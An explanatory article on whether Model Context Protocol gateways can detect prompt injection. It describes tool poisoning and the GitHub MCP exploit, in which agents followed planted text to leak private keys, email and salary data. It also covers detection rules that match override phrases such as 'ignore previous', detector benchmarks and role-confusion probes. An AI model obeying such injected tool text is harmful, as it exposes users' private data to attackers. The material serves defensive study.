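# Can Model Context Protocol gateways detect prompt injection?

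## How an agent calls tools through MCP, and where a gateway sits

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database or changing a file in a code repository. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for making that connection. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and developers adopted it quickly. In the release post Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main development kits.

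Tools bring outside text into the model's input. This allows prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow instructions its source had no authority to give. Many organisations therefore connect their agents to their tools through a gateway, a proxy that can read, change, log or block MCP messages. Whether the gateway can detect prompt injection depends first on which messages pass through it.

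### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, for example one that reads and writes files or one that queries a company's database. A client is a component inside the host that maintains the host's connection to one server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code creating one client to connect to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another to connect to a server for local files. A server can run on the user's machine, where it exchanges messages with the client over standard input and output, or on a remote machine that the client reaches over HTTP.

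The model is not part of the protocol. The host holds the conversation and passes each server only what that server needs. This follows a design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. A gateway has the same limited view, although it may sit in front of several servers at once.

### One task, message by message

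Suppose a developer asks an agent to review the open issues in a public code repository. (An issue is a post on the repository's page in which someone reports a bug or asks for a change.) The host first has to find out which tools exist, so each client sends its server a message called `tools/list`. The server replies with a list that gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally specifies the parameters the tool accepts. Each parameter can also have a description. The sample tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gets the current weather for a location, according to its description, and its one parameter has the description "City name or zip code".

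The host merges the tools of all its servers into one registry and puts their descriptions into the model's context, the text from which the model computes its next words. The model has no other source of information about what a tool does. Where the descriptions go in the context depends on the model's maker. Anthropic's programming interface builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*. In the format OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models, the definitions go into the developer message, a block of instructions from whoever built the application.

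The model can now choose a tool. It writes a structured request, and other software carries it out; the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The host extracts the request from the model's output and passes it to the right client, which sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. In this example, the tool lists issues, and the argument is the name of the public repository.

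The server runs the tool and returns a result. Most results are text, but the protocol also allows images, audio, links to other files and embedded documents. If the call fails for an ordinary reason, such as a date in the wrong format, the server also returns the error message as a result. The specification recommends that clients show this message to the model so that it can try again. The host adds the result to the context, and the model then either requests another tool or writes its answer. A long task can repeat this cycle many times.

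### One stream of tokens

Once the issues are in the context, it contains text from the company that built the host, the developer who made the request, the programmers who described the tools, and strangers who filed issues. The model processes all of this text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. To distinguish these sources, the host or the model provider's software inserts role tags, which are special tokens that mark a stretch of text as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool.

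A message's role determines how much authority the model is meant to give it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that system prompts are meant to outrank user messages, and that tool outputs "should inform but not command". The cloud company Modal gives the full ranking for OpenAI's format, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant, tool. An attacker cannot simply give his text a higher role, because the application sets each message's role from outside, as OpenAI (2024) specified in an early account of its message format. The host will label anything a stranger writes in an issue as tool output.

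However, a language model has no built-in way to enforce the label. An operating system can mark a region of memory as data, which stops the processor from running it as code. In a language model, tokens with a tool tag enter the same computation as tokens with a user tag, and the tag is just one more input. Models mostly respect the ranking, treating tool text as information and user text as commands, because their developers trained them to. Ye and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers moved an instruction from one role to another and often got the same output.

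Some models follow the convention more reliably than others. Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page containing a hidden, fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The command always reached the model as tool output. Most of the models they tested obeyed it in 0 to 2% of attempts, but gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, obeyed in 26%. For most of the models, then, this plain attack doesn't support the software developer Simon Willison's claim that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens", though the same models did much worse on other attacks that Ye and colleagues found. They attribute the failures to role confusion, in which a model internally treats text as coming from a role other than the one on its label.

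### Where attackers put their text

Someone who types an attack straight into a chat window is injecting directly. Against agents the more important form is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in content that the agent will later process, such as a web page, an email or a bug report. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, credit Greshake and colleagues with the first formal account of it, and they identify three places where an attacker's text enters through MCP's tool messages:

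| Entry point | Message that carries it | When it can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | reply to `tools/list` | while the model plans which tools to use |
| Descriptions inside the input schema | reply to `tools/list` | while the model fills in a tool's arguments |
| Tool result | reply to `tools/call` | while the model works out what to do next |

The protocol has smaller side doors as well, since servers can also offer documents and ready-made prompt templates.

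Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description, schema or other metadata. The security company Invariant Labs coined the term in April 2025. For the company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer built a tool that adds two numbers and hid instructions in its description for the model to read the user's private login key and pass it along in a spare parameter. When they connected the tool to the coding agent Cursor, the agent did so. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the stolen key was not visible in the dialog.

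In a second experiment they connected two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one with another adding tool. The adding tool's description contained false instructions about how to send email, and Cursor then sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require anyone to use the adding tool, because the host puts every tool's description in the context. A gateway that handled only the email server's traffic would have received the misdirected email but not the description that caused it.

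Poisoned descriptions and poisoned results also carry different authority. A result arrives under the tool label, which ranks lowest. In the formats of Anthropic and OpenAI, a description goes into the system prompt or the developer message, so an attacker who controls it can place text where the model is trained to give it more authority than the user's request. However, descriptions are easier to check because they are few and seldom change. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer recommend that clients record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each one, so that a malicious server cannot win approval with an innocent description and swap in a harmful one later. Nobody can fingerprint results in advance, because each call may return new text.

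The software around the model does little to stop any of this. The MCP specification recommends, in a single line, that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model, but it gives no method for spotting instructions in data. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP clients and found that five had no static validation of tool metadata, meaning they did not check the text before the model received it. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of a dozen frameworks for building agents and found no intentional defence against tool poisoning in any of them. Gateway makers have put their products between client and server to fill this gap.

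### The repository case

The best-known demonstration of an attack through tool results is Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published that May by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. They set up an account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with several private repositories and a public one that contained a simple Pacman game. They connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server. Then, acting as the attacker, they filed an issue on the public repository. The issue was written as a friendly suggestion that the project give its author more credit, and it asked for information about the author and the author's other repositories.

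When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent read this one, fetched material from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked material included the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then very new, and every tool worked as designed. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner observe that many users switch to a setting that always allows them.

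Milanta and Beurer-Kellner staged this attack on demonstration repositories, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* calls it a proof of concept. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025), however, retells it in a series about real attacks on real businesses. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner also say that many off-the-shelf injection detectors fail to catch it, but they give no figures, and their company sold a competing kind of protection.

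The route was dangerous because a single server combined access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Willison describes this combination in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

A gateway sits between the client and the server. It accepts the client's messages as if it were the server and forwards them to the real server as if it were the client. Docker's gateway, for example, runs small programs called interceptors before and after each tool call. An interceptor that runs before can inspect, alter or block the request, and one that runs after can do the same to the response. Messages between the host and the model take another route, usually to the model provider's own interface, and do not pass through the gateway.

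The following is a slightly simpler version of the attack, in which the agent leaks the material in a public comment instead of opening a pull request.

| Step | What happens | Does the gateway see it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client sends `tools/list`; the GitHub server returns its tool definitions | Yes |
| 2 | The developer asks the host for a review of the public repository's open issues | No |
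| 3 | The host sends the model the system prompt, the tool definitions and the developer's request | No |
| 4 | The client sends `tools/call` to list the issues in the public repository | Yes |
| 5 | The server returns the issues, one of which contains the attacker's text | Yes |
| 6 | The host appends the issues to the context; the model processes them and produces its next request | No |
| 7 | The client sends `tools/call` to read files in the private repository | Yes |
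| 8 | The server returns the private files | Yes |
| 9 | The client sends `tools/call` to post a comment, containing private material, on the public repository | Yes |
| 10 | The host shows the developer the model's closing answer | No |

The gateway thus has three chances to intervene. It could flag the attacker's text when the issues come back, stop the call for private files, or stop the comment. Each is difficult. Issues are full of requests, so a polite suggestion to credit the author looks much like the rest. The account is allowed to read its own private files, and on another day the developer might ask the agent to do so. The gateway can't see whether the developer asked, because that request stays between the developer, the host and the model. Docker's own table of the attack labels the moment of injection "Cannot detect at this stage", and its product intervenes only when the agent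 tries to access the private repository.

### How to score a detector

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the gateway raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold the operator picks. Both rates therefore depend on that threshold.

Suppose a detector gives seven tool results a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Three of the results contain attacks and score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The other four are harmless and score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags two of the three attacks and one of the four harmless results, for a detection rate of 67% and a false-positive rate of 25%. An operator who finds that false-positive rate too high could raise the threshold to 0.85, which would remove the false alarm but also reduce the attacks detected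 from two to one.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", sums up performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. Three attacks and four harmless results make 12 pairs. The attack with a score of 0.9 beats all four harmless results, and the attacks at 0.7 and 0.4 beat three each, so the detector ranks 10 pairs of 12 correctly:

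AUROC = (4 + 3 + 3) / 12 ≈ 0.83

Random guessing would give an average AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.0. This detector scores 0.83, but it misses two out of three attacks when the operator allows no false alarms. A gateway has to run at a particular threshold, usually a strict one, and the AUROC does not measure the detector's performance at that threshold.

The choice of test items also affects the measured detection rate of a real scanner. Shaikh and Montaruli followed published recommendations to write a scanner that searches tool descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios (44%) and flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). But only 26 of the 45 scenarios targeted the description field. A scanner that reads descriptions is unlikely to catch an attack that arrives in a tool result, so the 44% reflects the mix of attacks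 in the test as well as the quality of the patterns.

All of these figures describe the detector, whereas the attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An injection that the gateway misses does not always lead to a successful attack, because the agent may receive the injected text and still carry on with the user's task.

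## The case for inspecting traffic

An attacker who wants to steer an agent through its tools has to get text into the model's context, and a server has to send that text to a client first. The argument for detecting prompt injection at the gateway is that the gateway can inspect this text, however the attacker phrases it, before the model processes it. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* applies the argument to mcp-context-protector, the security company's wrapper that sits between an AI application and an MCP server. The company argues that software in that position can check every message before it enters the context.

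The timing matters most for poisoned descriptions, an attack that Trail of Bits calls line jumping. A malicious description can influence the model as soon as the host loads it, so asking the user to approve each tool call may come too late. Scanning a server only at installation can miss an attack that its maker adds in a later update. Trail of Bits also considers registries of reviewed servers, but these have no standard process for reviewing code and no agreed list of attacks to look for.

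A gateway can also protect many agents at once. Fixing the dozen undefended agent frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined would require a dozen teams to act. mcp-context-protector communicates with both sides over ordinary MCP, so it works with any host and any server without changes to either. Trail of Bits contrasts this with the Extended Tool Definition Interface, a proposed protocol extension under which server makers would sign their tool definitions cryptographically. The company says the extension could be more robust in the long run, but it requires application and server developers to change how they work and someone to manage the signing keys. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to inspect traffic. It maps existing defences to the parts of an MCP system and finds most of them concentrated on the tools, with persistent gaps in the host,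 the transport between client and server, and the supply chain.

Finally, a gateway needs no access to the model. Providers of closed models generally do not let customers read the activations, so only the provider, or someone running an open model, can use a defence that relies on them. A text check works the same way with closed and open models, and an organisation can keep it when it changes models. Munirathinam (2026), who develops the open-source injection detector prompt-shield, adds in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that operators can audit a check outside the model independently of the model.

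Supporters of inspection propose using several tests that work in different ways, because they do not expect any one test to catch every attack. An attacker would then have to evade all of the tests with the same text.

### The inspection steps

*MCPXKIT* (2025) surveys earlier research on MCP defences and divides it into scanning servers and monitoring the interaction between client and server. A gateway monitors this interaction, but it can also run a scanner's tests on the descriptions that pass through it. It usually starts with the checks that need the least computation.

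The first step is to turn the message into text that the later tests can match. An attacker can write an instruction in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, or swap a Latin letter for a Cyrillic one that looks identical. A model may still understand the instruction, but a rule that searches for the exact words will miss it. Decoding turns Base64 back into readable text, and normalising replaces lookalike letters with standard ones. The wrapper mcp-context-protector applies this step to ANSI control codes, which tell a terminal how to display text and can hide part of it from a human reader. It replaces the invisible escape character with the letters ESC, which disables the code and shows a reviewer where it was.

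*MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a proxy that checks messages against pattern rules. Some rules search for phrases such as "ignore previous", for paths to files that hold passwords or login keys, and for an "IMPORTANT" tag, which attackers have used to mark hidden instructions in tool descriptions. Others look for shell commands (instructions to the operating system) and database commands. Together, the rules take less than two milliseconds per message, and an operator can add new ones without interrupting the service.

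Pattern rules work well on attacks that use attackers' typical vocabulary. Munirathinam tested prompt-shield's rules on 8,276 attack prompts from three academic benchmarks that he had not used in writing them, and the rules caught 63%. They caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only about 37% of the subtler ones, which read like ordinary requests. One of the benchmarks, InjecAgent, consists of fake tool results containing instructions, which is close to what a gateway would inspect. The rules caught 85% of those overall, but 39% of a group that stated a harmful request without an override phrase.

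A trained classifier is meant to catch paraphrases. It usually starts from an embedding model, which converts passages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. Developers then fine-tune it on labelled attacks and harmless texts to tell them apart. "Disregard every prior directive" shares no word with "ignore all previous instructions", but the two should get similar lists. According to Munirathinam, these classifiers produce a substantial number of false positives on legitimate text about attacks. In a code repository, that could include a bug report describing a prompt injection.

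Next, a second language model reviews the text. MCP-Guard gives this model a short prompt to act as a security auditor and answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". Unlike a list of phrases, the model can take into account what a passage means. But it is slower, and because it reads the attacker's text, the attacker can write instructions for it too.

The gateway then uses the scores to decide whether to allow the message, refer it to a person, clean it or block it. In mcp-context-protector, users can have an outside detector, such as Meta's LlamaFirewall, scan every tool response. If the detector flags a response, mcp-context-protector quarantines it and sends the application an error message explaining why. The user can read the response in a separate program and, if the alarm was false, release it so that the application can fetch the original text. This keeps a false positive from ending the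 task, but someone has to be available to review the response.

Munirathinam calls the version of this process that runs on tool results a Tool-Result Boundary Gate. The gate intercepts what a tool returns before the host adds it to the context, runs several detectors on it, and assigns any alarm to a family of attacks. The operator decides in advance, for each family or tool, whether to block the result, pass it on with a warning, or put it in a structure that marks it as quoted data. Munirathinam claims credit only for naming the design. He found four other research systems, all published between April and July 2026, whose developers had arrived at it independently.

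Not every step is equally useful on every kind of message:

| Step | Tool descriptions | Call arguments | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising and decoding | Exposes hidden characters | Exposes encoded commands or data | Exposes hidden characters and encoded instructions |
| Pattern rules | Hidden tags, secret file paths | Shell and database commands, secret file paths | Override phrases, suspicious addresses |
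| Classifier | Text resembling known poisoned descriptions | Often too little prose to judge | Text resembling known injections |
| Second language model | Does the description give orders unrelated to the tool? | Does the call look harmful? | Does the data contain instructions for the agent? |
| Possible action | Withhold the tool | Reject the call | Quarantine, clean or block the result |

Some evidence suggests that different kinds of detectors can catch attacks that others miss. One of prompt-shield's detectors looks for a sudden change in writing style, on the theory that an injection adds a second author to a document. It ignores texts of fewer than 100 tokens, because style is hard to measure in so little text. Munirathinam wrote 20 attacks below that limit, and the style detector caught none. The full set of 34 detectors blocked all 20, and blocked 14 with its trained classifier switched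 off.

However, Munirathinam had adapted those attacks to only one detector. His other test used 50 generated business documents, 30 of which contained an injection written in the tone of the surrounding text. The combined detectors, again without the trained classifier, caught 22 of the 30 and flagged two of the 20 clean documents. They did worst on requests that sounded like normal administration, catching one of six attempts to make the model reveal its system prompt. Both tests are small, and Munirathinam was testing his own software.

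### Pinning descriptions

A gateway can detect a changed tool description without recognising the change as an attack. It can record each description when someone first approves it and compare every later version with that record. The hashes that Beurer-Kellner and Fischer recommended suit this purpose, because changing a single character of a text produces a different hash. If a tool's approved description is "Adds two numbers" and the server later appends an instruction to read the user's login key, the new hash will not match the old one, and the gateway can withhold the tool.

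mcp-context-protector saves the approved configuration itself in a local database. When a user first connects a server, the wrapper blocks all of its tools and does not even forward their descriptions to the application. The user reviews the server's general instructions, its tool descriptions and the descriptions of the parameters, and then confirms that the server is trustworthy. From then on, the wrapper compares what the server sends with the saved copy. If a tool is new, or its description or parameters have changed, the wrapper blocks that tool until the user approves it. If the server's general instructions have changed, it blocks the whole server.

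An exact comparison catches every change to a description, however the attacker words it, so pinning is the gateway's most dependable test against a server that becomes malicious only after it is approved. But it also raises an alert when a developer corrects a spelling mistake. Some servers change often, for example because they give access to a large service that is still being developed. Trail of Bits warns that users who see too many alerts may miss a real attack or stop using the wrapper. It suggests that organisations with such servers have security engineers review the changes centrally.

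Pinning also depends on the first review. If the poisoned sentence is already there when the user approves the server, the wrapper will keep accepting it. Trail of Bits therefore lets users run a detection tool as an additional check during the review. Pinning doesn't protect against injections in tool results, which are new with each call.

### What MCP-Guard achieved

MCP-Guard combines three of the detection steps, and Xing and colleagues measured what each one contributes. The pattern rules run first and stop the process if they find a serious problem. A classifier built on E5, a multilingual embedding model, runs second, and the reviewing language model runs third. If the language model answers "unsure", MCP-Guard treats the text as unsafe when the classifier's estimated probability of an attack exceeds a threshold, such as 0.45.

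Xing and colleagues also assembled MCP-AttackBench, a collection of 70,448 attacks. Its size is a little misleading, because 68,172 of the attacks are jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to break its maker's rules. The researchers produced these by combining 38 templates with instructions written by GPT-4. Only 326 attacks are labeled "prompt injection", and the rest include several hundred shell and database commands. For the experiments, the researchers selected 2,153 attacks and added 3,105 harmless tool descriptions from an existing collection. They trained the classifier on 80% of this material and tested the system on the remaining 20%.

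Training raised the classifier's accuracy, the share of all items it labelled correctly, from 65% to 96%. The pattern rules together caught only 39% of attacks on the full test. Six of the seven rule sets also have published results on the type of attack they target, and on average they caught almost 99% of it. The seventh set, for prompt injection, has no separate published result. Xing and colleagues had narrowed the rules after early versions flagged too many harmless items, because the first stage immediately rejects anything it flags, while later stages can still catch an attack it misses.

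The numbers of attacks and harmless items in the test set are not given, but all the percentages reported for MCP-Guard fit 432 attacks and 621 harmless descriptions. The total, 1,053, is also almost exactly a fifth of the material. These counts make the results easier to compare. Recall is another name for the detection rate, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

| System | Attacks caught (of 432) | Harmless items flagged (of 621) | Recall | Precision | Time per check |
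|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules only | 168 | 4 | 38.89% | 97.67% | 2 ms |
| Classifier only | 404 | 14 | 93.52% | 96.65% | 55 ms |
| Rules and classifier | 406 | 17 | 93.98% | 95.98% | 49 ms |
| All three stages, with GPT-4o-mini | 430 | 40 | 99.54% | 91.49% | 506 ms |
| All three stages, average of eight models | about 425 | about 103 | 98.47% | 81.80% | 456 ms |
| MCP-Scan | 370 | 1 | 85.65% | 99.73% | 613 ms |
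| SafeMCP | about 424 | about 209 | 98.05% | 66.94% | 2,293 ms |
| MCP-Shield | 404 | about 460 | 93.50% | 46.70% | 6,212 ms |

The reviewing model accounts for only a small part of the impressive 98.47% average recall. The rules and the classifier alone caught 406 attacks in about 50 milliseconds. Adding GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, caught 24 more, flagged 23 more harmless descriptions, and took ten times as long. This third stage, the reviewing model, increased false positives with all eight models that Xing and colleagues tried, although they present it as a way of minimising them.

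The increase in false alarms depended on the model. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the full system caught 427 attacks and flagged 36 harmless descriptions in 91 milliseconds. It was faster than GPT-4o-mini, raised fewer false alarms and caught nearly as many attacks. With the older Llama 2 13B, it flagged 259 harmless descriptions, or 42% of the total. Averaged over all eight models, it flagged about one harmless description in six. An operator would choose one of the better models, so those results are a fairer measure of what the design can do.

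Xing and colleagues also ran the three competing scanners with GPT-4o-mini. MCP-Guard was faster than all of them and caught more attacks. It was also far more precise than SafeMCP and MCP-Shield, although Xing and colleagues counted both "suspicious" and "malicious" verdicts from the other scanners as alarms, which may have lowered those scanners' precision. Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan missed 62 attacks and raised one false alarm, while MCP-Guard missed two attacks and raised 40 false alarms. Which of these two is better depends on how many harmless items pass through for each attack. Attacks made up 41% of the test items, and the same error rates would give much lower precision at a gateway where attacks are rare.

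This is good evidence that a layered system can recognise attacks resembling those it was trained on, and do so quickly enough to be used between an agent and its tools. It is weaker evidence that the system can detect attacks in tool results. The reviewing model was prompted to analyse a "tool description", and all the harmless items were tool descriptions. The test therefore contains no harmless emails, web pages or bug reports, which are full of requests and vary far more than tool descriptions.

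### What gateway products inspect

Installing a gateway does not automatically provide any of these tests. agentgateway, an open-source proxy for agent traffic, lets operators attach them. In a post on MCP guardrails, agentgateway (2026) describes a two-part interface that lets an outside policy server check requests on their way to a tool and responses on their way back. *About MCP guardrails* says these checks can reject or rewrite a message, but run only for the message types the operator selects. An earlier edition of the same page says that methods the operator has not listed bypass the check.

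Even the sample policy in that edition leaves a gap. It checks `tools/call` messages in the request phase and `tools/list` messages in the response phase, so the policy server would receive the arguments of each call and the description of each tool, but never a tool's result. An operator who copied the sample would not check the route that the GitHub attack used. Checking `tools/call` messages in both phases would close the gap.

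Even then, how well detection works depends on the policy server. The example server in agentgateway's *Set up MCP guardrails* rejects any tool whose name contains the word "forbidden" and adds a note to each description. It demonstrates the interface and is not offered as a defence against injection. Two features of the interface do help a real detector. By default, the gateway rejects a message when the policy server is unreachable, so an attacker can't bypass the check by crashing the server. In the newer edition, the gateway also merges the tool lists of several servers before checking them. This lets a detector compare the descriptions with each other, which it would need to do to notice that an addition tool's description contains instructions about email.

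agentgateway can also sit between the host and the model provider, where it has separate filters called prompt guards. Since version 1.5, according to agentgateway's *Release notes*, an operator can have these filters scan tool inputs and outputs inside a request to the model. This too is off unless the operator switches it on, and it works only with pattern rules. The next version's additions to the guards, in agentgateway's *Release notes* for 1.6, include a setting for what happens when an outside detection service fails and a checksum test that makes the credit-card filter more accurate.

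Other vendors emphasize similar features. Glama's *Changelog* (2026) reproduces the list of changes for the January release candidate of ContextForge, IBM's gateway. The headline features are access control, a central point for policy decisions, and circuit breakers, which cut off a tool that keeps failing. One security fix addressed patterns in the gateway's own validators and plugins that an attacker could exploit by sending text that takes extremely long to match. Pattern rules take little compute on ordinary text, but an attacker can use a badly written one to stall the gateway.

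MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, lists many policies for its Omni Gateway. Several inspect content, including one that sends text to Model Armor, Google Cloud's filtering service. However, MuleSoft describes that policy as evaluating "LLM prompts and responses", and its simplest pattern filter as blocking requests to a language model. These filters work on the path between the host and the model. A customer who buys a gateway with "guardrails" therefore has to ask which path they are on, as well as what they detect. None of these vendors' pages gives a detection rate.

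### The repository attack in the pipeline

Suppose an operator has turned on every gateway check and the GitHub attack begins. The client requests the tool list, and GitHub's official server returns descriptions that match the approved copies. Pinning correctly finds nothing, because the attacker hasn't changed the server. The agent then requests the issues in a public repository, and the arguments contain only that repository's name.

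The attack is in the issue that this call returns. The issue is in plain English, so normalising changes nothing. It makes a friendly request for information about the author and the author's other repositories, and contains no override phrase, hidden tag or path to a login key. Munirathinam's pattern rules caught a little over a third of the attacks that, like this one, read like ordinary requests. The classifier might do better, but only if its developers trained it on injections this polite and on enough real issues to tell the difference.

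The reviewing model has the best chance of detecting the injection. It could flag the issue because a bug report rarely includes a request to gather information from outside the repository and publish it. It could also allow the request because open-source projects often credit their authors. Trail of Bits acknowledges that its own wrapper, which lacks the conversation history, cannot determine whether a call matches the user's intentions.

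If the reviewer flags the issue, the gateway quarantines the result, the developer reads the issue and leaves it there, and the agent never receives the instruction. If the reviewer passes the issue, the gateway can still block the call for the private files, even though the account is allowed to make it, or the pull request that publishes their contents. The pull request contains a salary and the name of a private project, but a salary, unlike a credit card number, has no distinctive format, and a rule can recognise the project's name only if the operator has listed it.

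The same pipeline could detect the attack in Invariant Labs' adding tool much more easily. The tool's description contained an instruction to read a private login key, so a pattern rule could match the file path and a reviewer could see that the instruction had nothing to do with addition. If the server had added the instruction after the user approved the tool, pinning would have stopped it without the pattern rule or the reviewer.

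## The case that the decisive evidence is inside the model

The friendly issue in the GitHub attack is hard to judge by its wording, because the harm depends on what the agent does with it. An agent might treat the issue as material for the review and tell the developer that a stranger wants the author to get more credit, or it might treat the issue as an instruction and start reading private files. The gateway receives the same messages in both cases until the agent makes its next call.

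Some researchers look for prompt injection inside the model. They argue that an injection succeeds when the model mistakes tool text for a user's command. This happens while the model processes its context, between MCP messages, so the mistake does not appear in the traffic unless the agent acts on it.

Ye and colleagues develop this view in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, which distinguishes two ways a model can resist an injection. With role perception, the model recognises a web page as tool output and ignores any command in it, whatever the wording. With attack memorisation, the model has learned in training that certain requests, such as those for files containing secrets, are common attacks. A model that relies on memorisation remains vulnerable to attacks unlike those it has learned.

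Ye and colleagues think current models mostly depend on memorisation, since human attackers who keep adapting can still defeat models with nearly perfect scores on fixed tests. A gateway's pattern rules and classifiers have a similar weakness, because their makers also build them from known attacks.

Watching whether an agent obeys can't confirm this explanation, because an agent that obeys may have mistaken the source of the command or identified it correctly and obeyed anyway. To distinguish these cases, Ye and colleagues had to measure how a model represents the source of a text.

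### How a role probe works

At each layer, or stage of processing, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for each token it reads. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from these activations, in this case the token's role.

A probe trained on ordinary conversations might reveal little about the effect of role tags. This would be the simplest method, since every token already has a tag, but users tend to ask questions and assistants to answer them, so the probe could do well just by recognising questions.

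Ye and colleagues avoided this by using the same content for every role. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text that were not written as conversations and made five copies of each, one for each kind of tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Their plain-language write-up gives the phrase "Beginners BBQ Class!" as an example. Since the words are identical, any difference in the copies' activations has to come from the tags. For models whose format puts reasoning before the answer, they also added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its role.

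They then ran the copies through the model, recorded the activations of the words but not of the tags, and trained a separate probe for each layer. A probe multiplies a token's activations by learned weights to get one score per role, and converts the five scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability for the user role is the token's Userness:

Userness = exp(user score) / sum of exp(score) over all five roles

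If a token scores 3 for user, 1 for tool and 0 for each other role, its Userness is 20.1 / 25.8, or about 78%, and its Toolness, the probability for the tool role, is about 11%. The probe is linear because each score is a weighted sum, so it works only if the model represents each role along a consistent direction in its activations.

The probes' training data contained no conversations, so Ye and colleagues tested them on a chat with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The user's words averaged 74% Userness, and the assistant's answers averaged 96% on the matching score for assistant text. Probes trained only on the effect of tags should have failed to distinguish the roles without them, but when the researchers removed all the tags, the averages were 75% and 92%. When they put the whole chat inside user tags, the assistant's answers still scored 92% as assistant text and only 1% as user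 text.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents text that sounds like an assistant in much the same way as text with an assistant tag. When the sound and the tag conflict, the sound has more influence.

### User text inside tool tags

The dangerous case for an agent is text that sounds like a user but sits inside tool tags. Ye and colleagues wrapped 200 real conversations from two public collections in tool tags and measured the Userness of the parts that people had written. It did not drop to almost nothing, which it would have done if tags determined the role.

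| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

In the middle layers, the tool tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The pattern held in other layers.

The text in this test came from people chatting with an assistant. Harmless tool results, such as emails and bug reports, can sound just like it, so an alarm triggered by high Userness in text under a tool tag would probably often be false.

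### Userness and attack success

Ye and colleagues next tested whether Userness predicts what an agent does. They again had an agent summarise a web page with a hidden upload command, this time using only gpt-oss-20b. They kept the command the same but used 212 versions of the text around it, which gave different impressions of where the command came from. They measured the command's average Userness and recorded whether the agent carried it out in 1,000 attempts.

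They then sorted the attempts into groups by Userness. The attack's success rate rose almost steadily from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Measuring Userness requires only the input, so it can be done before the agent writes anything.

Some versions explicitly attributed the command to a user, and those might have been better attacks for reasons other than their Userness. Ye and colleagues checked this with a regression that controlled for the role each version claimed. Their result implies that, among versions claiming the same role, ten more percentage points of Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. The claimed role also had some influence of its own, so Userness did not capture everything that made an attack work.

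All 1,000 attempts contained an attack, so there were no harmless pages from which to calculate a false-positive rate, and the rise from 2% to 70% doesn't show how well a detector would perform. The researchers also varied only text inside the tool result, where a gateway could have read it. The internal measurement predicted success, but a good text classifier might have done so too. Other studies test this by comparing the two directly.

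Another experiment gives a better reason to think that the text alone is not enough. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens into each. The probe gave the system role a probability of nearly 100% for untagged text at the beginning, but about 5% for the real system prompt. The role a model assigns to a text can therefore depend on where the text falls in the context. A gateway receives the text but not its position, because the host assembles the context. However, this test covered only one model and the system role, and position may matter less for tool results.

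In other experiments, forged reasoning exploited the same confusion and succeeded about 60% of the time against models that had resisted nearly every standard attack. According to the write-up, leading closed models now mostly resist this attack.

### Is role confusion the whole explanation?

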